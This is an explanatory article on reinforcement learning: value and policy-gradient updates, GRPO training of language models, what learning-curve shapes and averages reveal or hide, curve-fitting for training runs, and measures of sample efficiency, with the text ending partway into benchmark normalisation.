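# Learning curves, generalisation and the noticing of reward patterns in reinforcement learning

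## Policies, rewards and the two basic ways of learning from feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The agent tries a move, receives a score, and becomes more or less likely to repeat the move depending on that score. Nobody shows it the right move. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs and robots, psychologists use its equations to describe how people and animals learn from gains and losses, and AI companies use it as a late stage in training large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

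Researchers usually track an agent's progress with a learning curve, a plot of its score against its experience. A rising curve is good evidence that the agent's behaviour has improved, but much weaker evidence about whether it has learned a trick that works only on the training problems or a method that carries over to others. The curve also leaves open whether the agent has in any sense noticed the pattern in its rewards, or whether the rewards have simply shaped its behaviour to fit that pattern. Telling these cases apart requires a fairly exact understanding of how a reward changes a learner.

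A program that has to find its way out of a maze is an example of an *agent*. Its *state* is the square it stands on, and its *action* is a step in some direction. Everything outside the agent is the *environment*, which responds to each action with a new state and a *reward*, a single number. Here the reward is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for any other step. One run from entrance to exit is an *episode*, and the *return* is the total reward over the episode. Designers often discount the return by multiplying each reward by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, an exit on the third move gives a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, and an exit on the tenth gives about 0.39. Without the discount, every successful run has a return of exactly 1, however long it takes, so the program has no incentive to find a shorter route.

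The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, often by giving each action a probability. The *value* of a state, or of an action in a state, is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. Value can easily differ from immediate reward. Stepping onto the last square before the exit earns no reward, but that square has a high value because the next step earns a reward of 1.

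### Learning values

One family of methods estimates values and lets the policy follow from them. The simplest case has a single state and episodes of one action each, like a slot machine with several levers. For each lever the agent stores a number Q, its estimate of what the lever pays. After a pull that earns reward r, it applies one rule:

Q becomes Q + a(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward estimated. The step size a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this error that the agent corrects in each update. Suppose a is 0.1, Q starts at 0 and the lever gives a reward of 1 every time.

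| Trial | Q before | Error (r − Q) | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.271 |
| 7 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.522 |
| 22 | 0.891 | 0.109 | 0.902 |
| 44 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.990 |

Each trial removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n trials Q equals 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Q passes 0.5 on trial 7 and 0.9 on trial 22, then takes another 22 trials to reach 0.99. The reward is the same on every trial, so learning slows only because the error shrinks.

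Q rises faster with a larger step, passing 0.9 on the fourth trial when a = 0.5, but it also fluctuates more when rewards are noisy. If the lever gives a reward of 1 on seven pulls in ten and 0 on the rest, Q climbs towards 0.7 and then keeps fluctuating around it. At a = 0.1, a win lifts Q from 0.7 to 0.73 and a miss drops it to 0.63, while at a = 0.5 the same outcomes move it to 0.85 or 0.35. An agent can instead shrink the step as it goes, using 1 on the first pull, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third. Q is then the plain average of all rewards so far, which converges but adjusts slowly if the lever's reward rate later changes.

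The agent still needs a rule for turning values into choices. If it always pulls the lever with the highest Q, it can get stuck on a mediocre one because it never tries the others, so most methods make the choice partly random. A common choice is the softmax rule, which makes the probability of pulling each lever proportional to e raised to the power βQ, where β sets how strongly the agent favours levers with higher Q. If there are two levers, β is 3 and the second lever's Q stays at 0, the agent pulls the first lever half the time at the start, 69% of the time when its Q reaches 0.271, and 94% of the time when it reaches 0.9.

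In tasks with several steps, the rule is the same except that the target is r plus the discounted value of the state the agent lands in, instead of r alone. In the maze, the square next to the exit gains value first, then the square before it, and so on back towards the entrance.

The same arithmetic describes learning in people and rats fairly well. *Conditioned associations and economic decision biases* fitted it to people who chose between pairs of stimuli to win or avoid losing £10, with every Q starting at zero. *Modulation of value-based decision making behavior* fitted it to rats choosing which of two holes to nose-poke. It counted a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and left the unchosen hole's value unchanged. A good fit means that the arithmetic describes the choices, but it doesn't show whether a person had worked out which stimulus paid.

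The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner had proposed the rule for conditioning in 1972 and used it to explain an effect called blocking. If an animal is trained until a tone reliably predicts food, and the tone is then presented together with a light before the same food, the animal learns little or nothing about the light. Under the error rule, this happens because the tone already predicts the food, so there is almost no error left to drive learning about the light. This explanation does not require the animal to recognise that the light adds no information.

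### Learning action probabilities directly

The other family adjusts the policy directly, without the estimates. Each action has a numerical preference, which the softmax rule turns into a probability. After an action, the agent compares the reward with a baseline, typically the average of recent rewards. If the reward is above the baseline, the agent raises its preference for that action and lowers its preferences for the others. If the reward is below the baseline, it does the opposite. These are called policy-gradient methods because, on average, each update moves the preferences in the direction that increases expected reward fastest.

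The agent again has two levers, both with preference 0 and so with probability one half. It pulls the first and earns 1 against a baseline of 0.5. The first lever's preference rises by the step size, times the reward minus the baseline, times one minus the lever's current probability, which is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The second lever's preference falls by the same amount. The probability of pulling the first lever is now 51.25%. If the pull had earned 0, the probability would have dropped to 48.75%.

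The baseline affects how quickly and steadily the agent learns, but not the average direction of learning. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 4 and the other 5. Without a baseline, pulling the worse lever makes it *more* probable, because 4 is above zero. The better lever is reinforced more strongly when pulled, so the average update still favours it, but the policy fluctuates more along the way. With a baseline of 4.5, pulling the worse lever immediately makes it less probable.

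The two methods also differ in what the agent stores. Q is a forecast of reward, in the same units as the reward. Only the difference between the two preferences affects the policy, so adding 1,000 to both leaves the policy unchanged, and neither preference can be read as a forecast of reward.

### Training a language model on its own answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network, turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token, so the model is already a policy. The state is the question plus whatever the model has written, the action is the next token, and an episode is a complete answer, usually with a single reward at the end.

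The reward used to come mostly from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for this stage of training, replaced that network with a program that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise. It named the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The method suits mathematics, where a program can compare final answers, and code, where it can run tests. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe it as a dominant way of fine-tuning models for reasoning. Its variants stabilise training in different ways, but they share the classic objective of maximising the expected reward, averaged over the training questions and the answers that the model samples.

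A policy-gradient method needs a baseline, and for a language model a good one is expensive. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a value network alongside the policy, often about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper route, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, the grader (the checking program) scores each one, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is then

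advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct, each earning a reward of 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If all are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. This is a practical problem on hard questions, and *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that one later variant, DAPO, drops questions on which no sampled answer is correct.

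The update then raises the probability of every token in answers with positive advantage and lowers it in answers with negative advantage. Every token in an answer carries the same advantage, so a muddled step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. *DeepSeekMath* also tries scoring each reasoning step separately, for a similar reason. The algorithm keeps the changes small in two ways. It stops counting gains from further change once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the model wrote the answer, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

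The size of the reward drops out of the formula, so the advantages are identical whether right and wrong answers get 1 and 0, 1 and −1, or 10 and 0. Some versions give a negative reward for wrong answers, as in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Dividing by the standard deviation seems to be optional in practice. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared dividing by the spread within each group, dividing by the spread across the whole batch, and not dividing at all, and found similar performance. All three versions still subtracted the group mean.

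The best-known run of this kind produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model, meaning the language model before reinforcement learning, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The rewards came from rules that checked the final answer and the format of the response. Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 updates, for a total of about 5.3 million sampled answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most systems trained on verifiable rewards were using GRPO by August 2025.

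### Weights and context

The methods described so far change an agent by changing stored numbers, such as Q-values, preferences or a network's weights. A language model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed, because its next token depends on both the weights and the context (the text so far). A user who asks for shorter replies gets them for the rest of the conversation, but the next user gets replies of the usual length. This is called *in-context adaptation*, and it disappears with the context, whereas a change in the weights affects every later conversation.

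DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows both ways of learning from feedback. In one published answer, an intermediate version of the model squares an equation, works on for a few lines, writes "Wait, wait", and starts again from the original equation. The weights did not change between the two attempts; the model was responding to its own earlier text. During training, however, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in such passages, because reward had changed the weights in a way that made this kind of in-context correction more probable.

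Engineers can even change the weights while the context stays the same. In the set-up that Khatri and colleagues preferred, some processors generate answers while others compute updates. The processors generating answers receive new weights as soon as they are available, sometimes halfway through an answer. The new policy then generates the rest of the answer, using stored computations that the old policy made on the earlier text.

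The distinction affects what information about its rewards a model can receive during training. Under GRPO, the model writes each of its 16 answers from the question alone. The training program uses the scores to compute the change in the weights, but GRPO does not add them to the text the model reads. If someone pasted a score into the conversation, the model might well respond to it, but that would be in-context adaptation, not a weight update.

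So neither update rule requires the agent to represent reward as something in the world, with a source and a reason. A value learner does represent reward in a limited sense, because it forecasts the amount, but Q passes 0.9 on trial 22 whether the lever delivers reward because of a spring, a fault in the counter or an experimenter behind a screen. A policy-gradient learner need not hold even the forecast, and under GRPO the weights change identically for a reward of 1 and a reward of 10. This is one basis for the argument that reward is not what a trained agent optimises for. A large network might well develop a representation of reward as something in the world if it helped to produce rewarded answers. The update rule does not rule this out, and only experiments can show whether it happens.

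How fast a trained agent learns, what it has learned, and whether it represents why it received the rewards are therefore separate questions.

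## What a learning curve shows and what it hides

Researchers choose what each axis of a learning curve measures, and the same run can look quite different depending on their choices. The horizontal axis may count episodes, single steps in the environment, updates to the weights, or compute, which is the amount of calculation used for training. The vertical axis may show the return that the agent collects while it trains, or its score on problems kept out of training.

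A program learning a maze might wander for 1,000 steps in each of its first 10 episodes, then find a route and need only 10 steps in each of the next 90. A learning curve plotted against episodes shows the improvement a tenth of the way along the axis, which makes the program look like a fast learner. If the axis counts steps instead, the improvement comes after 10,000 of the 10,900 steps, more than nine-tenths of the way along.

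Compute can also be measured in different units. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, count FLOPs, the individual arithmetic operations in training, because clock time also depends on how efficiently the hardware runs each stage. Khatri and colleagues count GPU-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they run. When they let the processors that generate answers keep working instead of waiting for the next update, the score rose faster per GPU-hour towards about the same ceiling. They attribute the faster rise mainly to less idle time, so a steeper curve doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned more from each answer.

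What a curve shows depends just as much on the score plotted on its vertical axis. An agent that still tries random actions during training gets a lower return than its policy could earn without them, and a high return on problems it has practised many times may reflect memory of those problems. A held-out score can avoid both difficulties, but only for problems like the training ones. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 mathematics questions from a pool of about 53,000 and tested the model on them every 100 training steps, with 16 answers per question. When they trained with small batches, this held-out score kept rising after scores on separate benchmarks had stalled.

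The scoring rule can also change the curve's shape. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the grader gives credit only if all ten are right. If accuracy per step rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, the share of fully correct solutions rises from 11% to 35% to 90%. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, warns that all-or-nothing scoring can turn a curve that slows from the start into an S-shaped one. He cites work that traced the sudden appearance of new abilities in one language model largely to this kind of scoring. Any single-number summary of a curve, such as the area under it or the time to reach a threshold, depends on all of these choices.

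### Where the shapes come from

The simplest learning curve comes from the value rule. With a step size of 0.1 and a lever that always gives the same reward, each pull removes a tenth of the remaining error. Any process that removes a constant fraction of what remains produces an exponential approach to a ceiling. The curve is steepest at the start, and in this case the gap halves about every 6.6 pulls. The horizontal axis must count pulls of that lever rather than all trials, because an agent that chooses the lever only half the time at first needs about twice as many trials to make the same early progress.

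A learning curve that is exponential on one axis can have a different shape on another. Suppose a program has a complete map of a maze and repeatedly recomputes the value of every square. With a discount factor of 0.9, each sweep through the squares cuts the largest error to at most nine-tenths of its size, so the error halves within seven sweeps. A program without a map has to find out where its moves lead by trying them. Novikov notes that the number of moves it needs grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error takes four times as many moves. The error is then proportional to experience raised to a fixed power, here −1/2, which makes the curve a power law. Each halving of the error on a power law multiplies the total experience by the same factor, whereas on an exponential curve it adds the same amount of experience.

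Novikov derives both shapes from one model of a learner by changing only its environment. The learner meets one situation at a time, drawn at random from a fixed set, and masters each situation the first time it comes up. The learning level after t trials is the probability that the next situation is one the learner has already mastered:

L(t) = 1 − Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᵗ

Here pₖ is the frequency of situation k, and (1 − pₖ)ᵗ is the probability that it has not come up in t trials. With 100 equally frequent situations, the formula reduces to 1 − 0.99ᵗ, an exponential curve. On average the learner has mastered 63% of the situations after 100 trials, 87% after 200 and 95% after 300.

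Many environments are less even, with a few common situations and a long tail of rare ones. If the frequency of the k-th most common situation is proportional to 1/k^(1+b), the unmastered share falls roughly as t to the power −b/(1+b), which is a power law. With b = 1 the power is −1/2, and the formula gives these figures:

| Trials | Unmastered share, 100 equally frequent situations | Unmastered share, heavy tail with b = 1 |
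|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 6.9% |
| 400 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 1,600 | 0.00001% | 1.7% |

The learner in the heavy-tailed environment starts ahead because the common situations come up almost at once, but ends far behind because the rest rarely come up. Both columns use the same learning rule. Novikov concludes that the shape of a curve mostly reflects the environment and only secondarily the learner. He also notes that theorists of neural-network training had independently found the same exponent, b/(1+b), with units of skill in place of situations.

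The model can also produce a ceiling. If the learner masters a new situation with probability 0.9 when it comes up, and forgets a mastered one with probability 0.1, the level settles at 90%. The curve flattens there because learning and forgetting balance, although the learner can still master every situation.

The shape of a learning curve also changes when the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so that each equal step multiplies experience by ten. A learner that faces 100 equally frequent situations and forgets nothing has mastered 1% of them after one trial, 10% after 10, 63% after 100 and nearly all after 1,000. This curve is steepest at the start on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis it is S-shaped, with a slow start.

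A policy that learns action probabilities directly can have a slow beginning on an ordinary axis too. Take two actions, one paying 1 and the other 0, and let p be the probability of the better one. The agent stores a single number, the logit, equal to log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half and strongly negative when p is close to 0. The expected reward is simply p, and its slope with respect to the logit is p(1 − p). A policy-gradient update therefore moves the logit, on average, at a speed proportional to p(1 − p). Each small change in the logit then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the speed of p itself is

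dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

where t is the number of updates times the step size. When p is small, the agent seldom tries the better action, so it seldom receives the reward that would favour it, and when the logit does move, p barely responds. At p = 0.5 the speed is 0.0625. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.000098, roughly 640 times slower. Integrating the equation gives the time that each stretch of the curve takes:

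| Rise in p | Time | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 94.9 | 44% |
| 10% to 90% | 26.6 | 12% |
| 90% to 99% | 94.9 | 44% |

The result is a long plateau, a sharp rise and a slow saturation. The update rule stays the same throughout, and the agent discovers nothing when the curve turns upwards. Training also changes the policy during the plateau. As p rises from 1% to 10%, its logit rises from −4.6 to −2.2, about halfway to zero.

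GRPO's division by the standard deviation shortens the plateau. A reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so with very large groups of answers the learning speed becomes (p(1 − p))^1.5, and learning is only about 127 times slower at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. With groups of 16, however, 85% of the groups at p = 0.01 contain no correct answer, so they contribute nothing to the update.

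Researchers have often given more complex explanations for plateaus in human learning. In 1899 William Bryan and Noble Harter found a plateau in people learning telegraphic code and attributed it to hidden reorganisation, as the learners moved from letters to words and from words to phrases. That may well be right for telegraphers, but a plateau alone is weak evidence for it, because a policy with one adjustable number also has a plateau, even though it has nothing to reorganise.

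### Smooth averages of sudden learners

Each of these curves describes a single learner. Published curves often average over many learners, and the average can have a shape that no individual curve has. Suppose 100 people sort pictures into two categories, and each person guesses with 50% accuracy until some trial, then answers perfectly from that trial on. If a different person makes this jump on each trial from 1 to 100, the group average rises in a straight line from 50% to 100%, by half a percentage point per trial. The group appears to improve gradually, even though each person improved all at once.

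Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated a less tidy version of this. Their 50 simulated learners each completed 100 blocks of six trials, and each jumped from near-chance to near-perfect accuracy at a block drawn from a bell curve centred on block 50. Average accuracy again rose smoothly and gradually.

Psychologists have long known about the problem. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) reports that Krechevsky insisted in the 1930s that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying each individual separately. In the 1950s William Estes warned that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average. Explicit analyses followed only about 50 years later. Gallistel and colleagues published one in 2004, and *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* (Deliano, Tabelow and colleagues, 2016)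 credits them with showing that changes in performance within a training session, which researchers had usually treated as a nuisance, are systematically related to learning.

Averaging over trials can easily hide those within-session changes, even in a single learner's curve. Researchers often score an animal over a whole session or a sliding window of trials. If performance jumps from 0 to 100% between two trials, a 31-trial window turns the jump into a gradual rise over about 30 trials. Deliano and colleagues reanalysed data from 20 gerbils that had to jump a hurdle within five seconds of the start of a series of tones to avoid a mild shock. Of the three animals whose trial-by-trial responses they show, one switched to avoiding the shock during the first session, another during the second, and the third at the break between the two. They recommend estimating each session separately, allowing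 the success rate to change inside the window, and choosing the window size by how well it predicts trials left out of the estimate.

A backward learning curve, a method that Smith and Ell take from Hayes, lines learners up so that averaging doesn't blur their jumps. Researchers choose a criterion, such as five correct answers out of six, and label the block at which each learner reaches it as block 0. They then average the blocks at the same distance from block 0. This recovers the sudden jump when applied to the simulated learners.

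The alignment can also create a false jump. Suppose a learner stays at 75% accuracy throughout, and the criterion is a single block with at least five of six correct. By definition, block 0 passed the criterion and the block before it failed, so their averages are 89% and 59%. The learner seems to improve by 30 points even though accuracy never changed. Requiring a long run of good blocks makes these jumps much rarer. Smith and Ell estimated the remaining distortion by simulating 676 combinations of accuracy before and after the criterion. They found almost no distortion at the accuracy levels people reach in rule-learning tasks, where the jump is about 40 points.

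Even a perfectly resolved individual curve records what a learner does, which can lag behind what it has learned. Moore and Kuchibhotla describe an experiment in which mice licked for water after one tone and had to hold back after another. On occasional probe trials with no water available, the mice told the tones apart early in training. On ordinary trials, the same discrimination emerged more slowly and varied more between animals, so a curve from ordinary trials alone makes learning look slower than it was. This evidence is suggestive but indirect because, as Moore and Kuchibhotla acknowledge, probe trials still rely on licking, which the mice learned when water was available.

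Learning curves for language models usually average over questions instead of learners, and they can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model starts with a 10% chance of answering one question correctly, a 1% chance on another and a 0.1% chance on a third, and training improves each question separately by the two-action rule. The chances reach 50% at times 13, 108 and 1,013. With thousands of questions whose starting chances are spread evenly over such orders of magnitude, the average climbs in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of training time, although most questions switch rather abruptly from mostly wrong to mostly right. Questions in a real run affect each other's progress, so the example shows only that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes on individual questions.

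### Curves fitted to language-model training

Companies would like to forecast the result of an expensive training run from its early part. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a recipe that allows this, and called the result ScaleRL. They describe the held-out score R after compute C with an S-shaped function:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the asymptote. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, since the fraction then equals (A − R₀)/2. B controls how steeply the score rises around that point. With B = 1.7, close to the value they found, the model has made 76% of its gain at twice C_mid, 91% at four times and 98% at ten times.

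Their largest test trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the S-curve to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, and its extension closely matched the scores over the second half of the run. The fit put the asymptote, A, at 0.645, meaning 64.5% of answers correct. A power law fitted to the same range predicted an asymptote of 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the power law's prediction to 0.74 but did not change the S-curve's. They estimate an error margin of about 0.02 for A, based on three repeats of a smaller run.

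This is good evidence that the curve extrapolates for a stable recipe, but the test is narrower than the size of the run suggests. The forecast covers one doubling of compute, and the held-out questions come from the same pool as the training questions. The fit also leaves out roughly the first pass through the training data, when the score rises almost in a straight line. In a second run, with a larger model, the forecast extended further, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

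The asymptote depends on details of the training program, so it doesn't measure the most that a model can learn. The processors that generate answers and those that compute updates run different code, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the update formula uses the ratio between these probabilities. When Khatri and colleagues raised the precision of the network's final layer to 32 bits on both sets of processors, the fitted asymptote of their baseline method rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same model and questions. In the complete ScaleRL recipe, the same change helped the larger model but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter one, presumably because other parts of the recipe already kept its training stable.

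Curves can also cross. In the same experiments, larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but raised the final level, so the method that is ahead early in a run may not finish highest. The value A is best read as the ceiling for one model trained by one method on one set of questions.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the plateau typically appears only late in training, later than most runs with limited compute can reach. They compared the S-curve with a simpler log-linear law, under which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. They trained one model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, and continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute.

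Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The model trained on both subjects levelled off, and the S-curve matched its late scores better on several benchmarks and on average. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified softmax policy that chooses among strategies, either law closely approximates the true curve over a limited stretch. A good fit over such a stretch is therefore weak evidence for either law.

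Short runs cannot show how high the ceiling is. Suppose two S-curves both have B = 1, but one gains 30 points in total with C_mid at 3,000 GPU-hours, and the other gains 60 points with C_mid at 6,000. After 600 hours they have gained 5.0 and 5.5 points. Ordinary noise would hide that difference, yet the curves end 30 points apart. Khatri and colleagues could estimate the ceiling of the 100,000 GPU-hour run because the score was already bending towards it in the half they used for the fit.

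Shen and colleagues chose the log-linear law for this reason, and used it to ask how a model's earlier training affects its later learning curve. They worked with chess, where they could control everything the models had seen. They trained small language models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move of the solution was correct. Across 36 combinations of model size, earlier training and reinforcement learning, they arrived at this law:

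score = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Pretraining is the initial stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token. The pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts tokens in games it has not seen. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a reference amount fixed at 10²⁰ FLOPs. The function f therefore gives the expected score at C_ref, and g gives the number of points added by each tenfold increase in C.

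The loss closely predicted the score after reinforcement learning, with lower loss going with higher scores. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 at a reference amount of 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 0.99 at 10²⁰, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly. The loss predicted the score just before reinforcement learning less closely. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the slope and the logarithm of the number of tokens. The steepness of a reinforcement-learning curve therefore partly reflects what happened before reinforcement learning began, not only the reward or the algorithm.

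Shen and colleagues present the law as a local trend. They fitted it to puzzles of intermediate difficulty because stronger models approach the maximum score on easy puzzles, so their slopes shrink and they look like slower learners. They found the same pattern in mathematics with a billion-parameter model, stopping its pretraining at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to chess, although the mathematics test used only one model size.

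### Inferring the learner from the curve

Novikov argues that nobody can judge the structure of a learning system from its learning curve, because different systems can produce indistinguishable curves. A power law can come from a long tail of rare situations, from an average over learners who each follow an exponential at a different speed, or from a single network whose error has many components that shrink at different rates. He calls attempts to infer structure from the curve methodologically incorrect.

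For a single averaged curve, he is largely right. A straight line can come from learners that improve suddenly, a plateau can come from a policy with one adjustable number, and two different laws can fit the same 200 training steps almost perfectly. But his own results show that a curve can rule some learners out. He proves that if a learner of his kind never forgets and its environment never changes, its curve never falls, so a dip larger than noise rules out that combination. He also treats an exponential against computation, together with a power law against experience, as a sign that a fast process is running inside a slow one. He can infer this structure because he uses two curves with known axes.

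The larger gap in Novikov's argument is generalisation, which his model cannot represent, as he acknowledges. In the model, each situation is either mastered or not, and mastering one does not help with the others. This limits how fast the learner can improve. With 100 equally frequent situations, it will on average have met only 63% of them after 100 trials, and it cannot have mastered the rest. If a real learner in that environment handled 90% of situations after 100 trials, and could not have done so by guessing, it must have applied something it learned in the situations it had met to those it had not. The height of its curve would show this even if the curve were a perfect exponential.

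A held-out score, measured on situations withheld from training, gives a more practical version of the same test. A learner of Novikov's kind would never improve on these situations. The model that Khatri and colleagues trained improved on 1,000 questions it had never practised, so it cannot have been merely storing answers one question at a time. But a model would also improve on those questions if training had only made it use its existing methods more often, and the learning curve cannot show whether it did that or learned a new method.

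## Sample efficiency and how learners are compared

Learning curves are better suited to the narrower question of which of two learners needs less experience. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defines an algorithm's sample efficiency as one divided by the number of samples it needs to reach a given score on a given task. A sample here is one step in the environment, so an algorithm that needs half as many steps is twice as efficient. Which learner is more efficient can depend on the target score chosen.

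Suppose learner A has a score of 70(1 − e^(−t/20)) after t thousand steps, and learner B has a score of 90(1 − e^(−t/60)). Both start at 0. A approaches its ceiling three times as fast, but B's ceiling is 20 points higher.

| Measure | What it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to a score of 50 | How soon is the learner good enough? | 25,000 | 49,000 |
| Steps to a score of 75 | The same, for a harder target | never | 108,000 |
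| Score after 50,000 steps | How good is it on a fixed budget? | 64 | 51 |
| Score after 100,000 steps | The same, for a larger budget | 70 | 73 |
| Mean score over 100,000 steps | How well does it do along the way? | 56 | 46 |
| Mean score over 200,000 steps | The same, for a longer period | 63 | 64 |
| Asymptote | How good would it get with unlimited experience? | 70 | 90 |

A is 1.9 times as efficient as B at a target score of 50, 1.7 times at 60 and 1.03 times at 69. It has no efficiency at targets above 70 because it never reaches them. Dorner still prefers a fixed target to a fixed budget, since a doubled step count always means twice the experience and is easier to interpret than a doubled score, which may not mean doubled skill in any useful sense.

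A fixed budget suits cases where the data will run out, such as a robot that is available for one week. The two curves cross at about 88,000 steps, so A does better on any smaller budget and B on any larger one. Researchers also have to decide which policy to score. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, criticise reporting the score of the best policy found at any point in training. On the game Centipede, one older algorithm reached a high score early and then collapsed. Reporting only the best policy's score would hide that collapse. They recommend reporting the average score over the most recent 100 training episodes at several points in the run.

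The area under the curve is the mean score multiplied by the number of steps, so both fast learning and a high final level raise it. It can also hide a collapse, and by this measure the Centipede algorithm looks much better than its steadier rival. The choice of measure also affects the comparison in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), which compares an agent called Wayfarer with an established one, DreamerV3, mainly by their returns over the last tenth of training. When the paper uses the area under the whole curve instead, Wayfarer's mean improves relative to DreamerV3's, and Wayfarer matches or beats DreamerV3 on every summary measure.

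Another measure is the initial advantage, the difference between two learners' scores before either has trained on the task. Suppose a pretrained version of A starts at 40 and closes the gap to 70 at A's usual rate. It reaches 50 after 8,100 steps instead of 25,000, which makes it three times as efficient by Dorner's definition although it learns no faster. Khatri and colleagues avoid this confusion in their ScaleRL fits by using separate numbers for the starting score, the speed of approach and the asymptote.

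### Regret and sample complexity

Theorists usually compare a learner with the best possible policy. *Cumulative regret* is the total reward the learner has missed so far by not following that policy from the start. If the best policy would score 100, A has missed an average of 37 points per step over 200,000 steps, and B 36. On a single task, ranking learners by regret gives the same order as ranking them by area under the curve, as long as the curve shows the returns collected during learning.

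Regret is most informative about the long run. A will keep falling 30 points short of the best policy on each step, and B 10 points short, so the regret of each grows in proportion to the number of steps. A learner that eventually finds the best policy falls short by less and less, so its regret grows more slowly.

*Sample complexity* is the number of samples that guarantees a nearly optimal policy, with a stated margin ε and a stated probability of failure δ. Take two levers that each pay 1 or 0 at unknown rates. An agent pulls each lever n times and then commits to the one with the higher average. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, guarantees that its choice is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ if

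n ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(1/δ)

For a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, 600 pulls of each lever are enough. Halving the margin raises the number to about 2,400.

The guarantee must cover every possible pair of levers, so it often requires far more data than a particular pair needs. If one lever gives a reward on 90% of pulls and the other on 10%, a few dozen pulls make the difference obvious. An agent that still completes its 600 pulls of the worse lever misses 480 rewards on average. This loss would be serious in a medical trial, where regret measures how many patients received the worse treatment, but negligible in a simulator where only the final policy matters.

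### Why a few runs can mislead

The curves of A and B are exact, but real learners vary from run to run. A training program draws its initial weights and exploratory actions from a random-number generator, which researchers start with a different number, called a seed, for each run. Suppose two laboratories test the same algorithm on one game, where its true average score is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs. If each laboratory reports the average of three runs, there is a 54% chance that their results differ by at least 0.1, a fifth of the true average. If one laboratory instead reports the best of five runs, its expected result is 0.73.

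Real variation can be larger. *NASDAQ* (2026), which tests a new value-learning method, reports that an older agent, SPR, averaged 180 over five seeds on the game Bank Heist, with a 95% interval from 34 to 432.

Most benchmarks use many games, and a point in one game isn't worth the same as a point in another. Researchers therefore convert each result to a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

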